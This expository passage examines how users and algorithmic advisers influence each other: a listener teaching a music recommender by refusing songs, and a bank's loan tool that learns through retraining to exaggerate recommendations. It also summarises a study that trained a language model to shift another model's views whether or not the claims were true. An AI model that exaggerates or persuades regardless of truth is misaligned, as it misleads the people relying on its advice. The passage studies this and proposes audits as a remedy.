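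She can teach the platform by refusing to listen to the singer. This costs her some enjoyment now and brings her better recommendations later. Let $r_s$ be her reward from the singer and $r_c$ her reward from calm music. If she always accepts, she gets $r_s$ every time. If she refuses once, she gets nothing now and $r_c$ from then on. When she values each future recommendation at $\gamma$ times the one before it, refusing is better if $\gamma r_c > r_s$. In terms of her effective planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, the condition is

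$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_c}{r_c - r_s}.$$

If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, she has to look at least five recommendations ahead. If the singer is worth 9, she has to look ten ahead, because there is less to gain from teaching the platform. A user with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, which serves the platform's objective. The threshold applies when so many other users like the singer that the platform recommends the singer by default. If enough users want calm music, occasional refusals are sufficient.

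A signal that takes a little effort to send can make it easier for a user to teach the platform what she wants. Suppose the platform adds a "not interested" button that takes effort worth 1 to press, and that the singer holds her attention for twice as long as calm music. Pressing the button shows what she wants, because users who do want the singer have no reason to press it, so she doesn't have to refuse the singer every time. In Shirali's model, the button reduces the horizon she needs from 5 to 3.5.

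These results assume that users know their own rewards, that users with the same preferences act alike, and that the platform already knows how each type of user behaves. A platform that still had to learn how each type behaves might misread a refusal, for example as a sign that the user had left her desk.

A loan officer could try something similar by ignoring the tool for a while whenever it exaggerates. Compared with using two-cell recommendations when $b = 0.12$, ignoring the tool would raise her loss by 0.048 per case, and honest recommendations would lower it by 0.035 per case. If one month of ignoring the tool were enough to make it honest, she would make up for the extra loss in about six weeks. *The Algorithmic Advantage* conjectures that a patient decision-maker can eventually get the recommendation rule she prefers, at least if the program also puts weight on future rewards, but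 nobody has proved this yet.

### Retraining on people's reactions

Suppose a bank retrains its tool to bring officers' decisions closer to the bank's own ideal. If exaggerated recommendations have done that in the past, the tool will learn to exaggerate, even if no one at the bank plans to deceive the officers. How much control the bank gains depends largely on whether the officers adapt as quickly as the tool does.

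In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a small language model to argue for claims on controversial topics. They rewarded it when the receiver, another language model that didn't adapt, moved towards its position on a seven-point scale. The average shift after three rounds of argument rose from 0.21 points before training to 0.38 after it. The shift also rose with two receivers not used in training, from 1.34 to 1.67 with one but only from 0.80 to 0.86 with the other.

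The receivers in that study stayed the same throughout, much like an officer who reacts mechanically. Cheng and You asked 45 people whether one receiver's changes of mind looked reasonable, but did not test whether the arguments persuaded people. The training rewarded the model for winning support whether or not the claim was true, so a larger shift in the receiver's view doesn't mean the receiver became better informed.

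Bank officers probably fall between these receivers and the perfectly informed one in *The Algorithmic Advantage*. If they learn about the tool only from repayment records, each retraining can return their decisions to the bank's ideal until the records reflect the change, as happened when the two sides took turns. *The Algorithmic Advantage* suggests that an adviser that learns faster than its audience may overcorrect, and that communication could become less informative or collapse. This is also a conjecture, but it describes a monthly retraining schedule better than the model in which officers always know the current rule.

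The bank could shorten this delay by running each new version on past applicants whose outcomes it knows and telling officers what share repaid at each recommendation level. The officers could then respond to the current version instead of an older one. The bank would give up its temporary control over the average decision, but its officers would be better informed. An auditor would need the same figures for every version, because retraining can make an accurate tool inaccurate.

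Personalisation makes the balance harder to predict. A tool that learns from each officer separately can steer her more precisely, but it then learns mostly from her own decisions, which gives her a reason to consider how each decision will affect its later recommendations.
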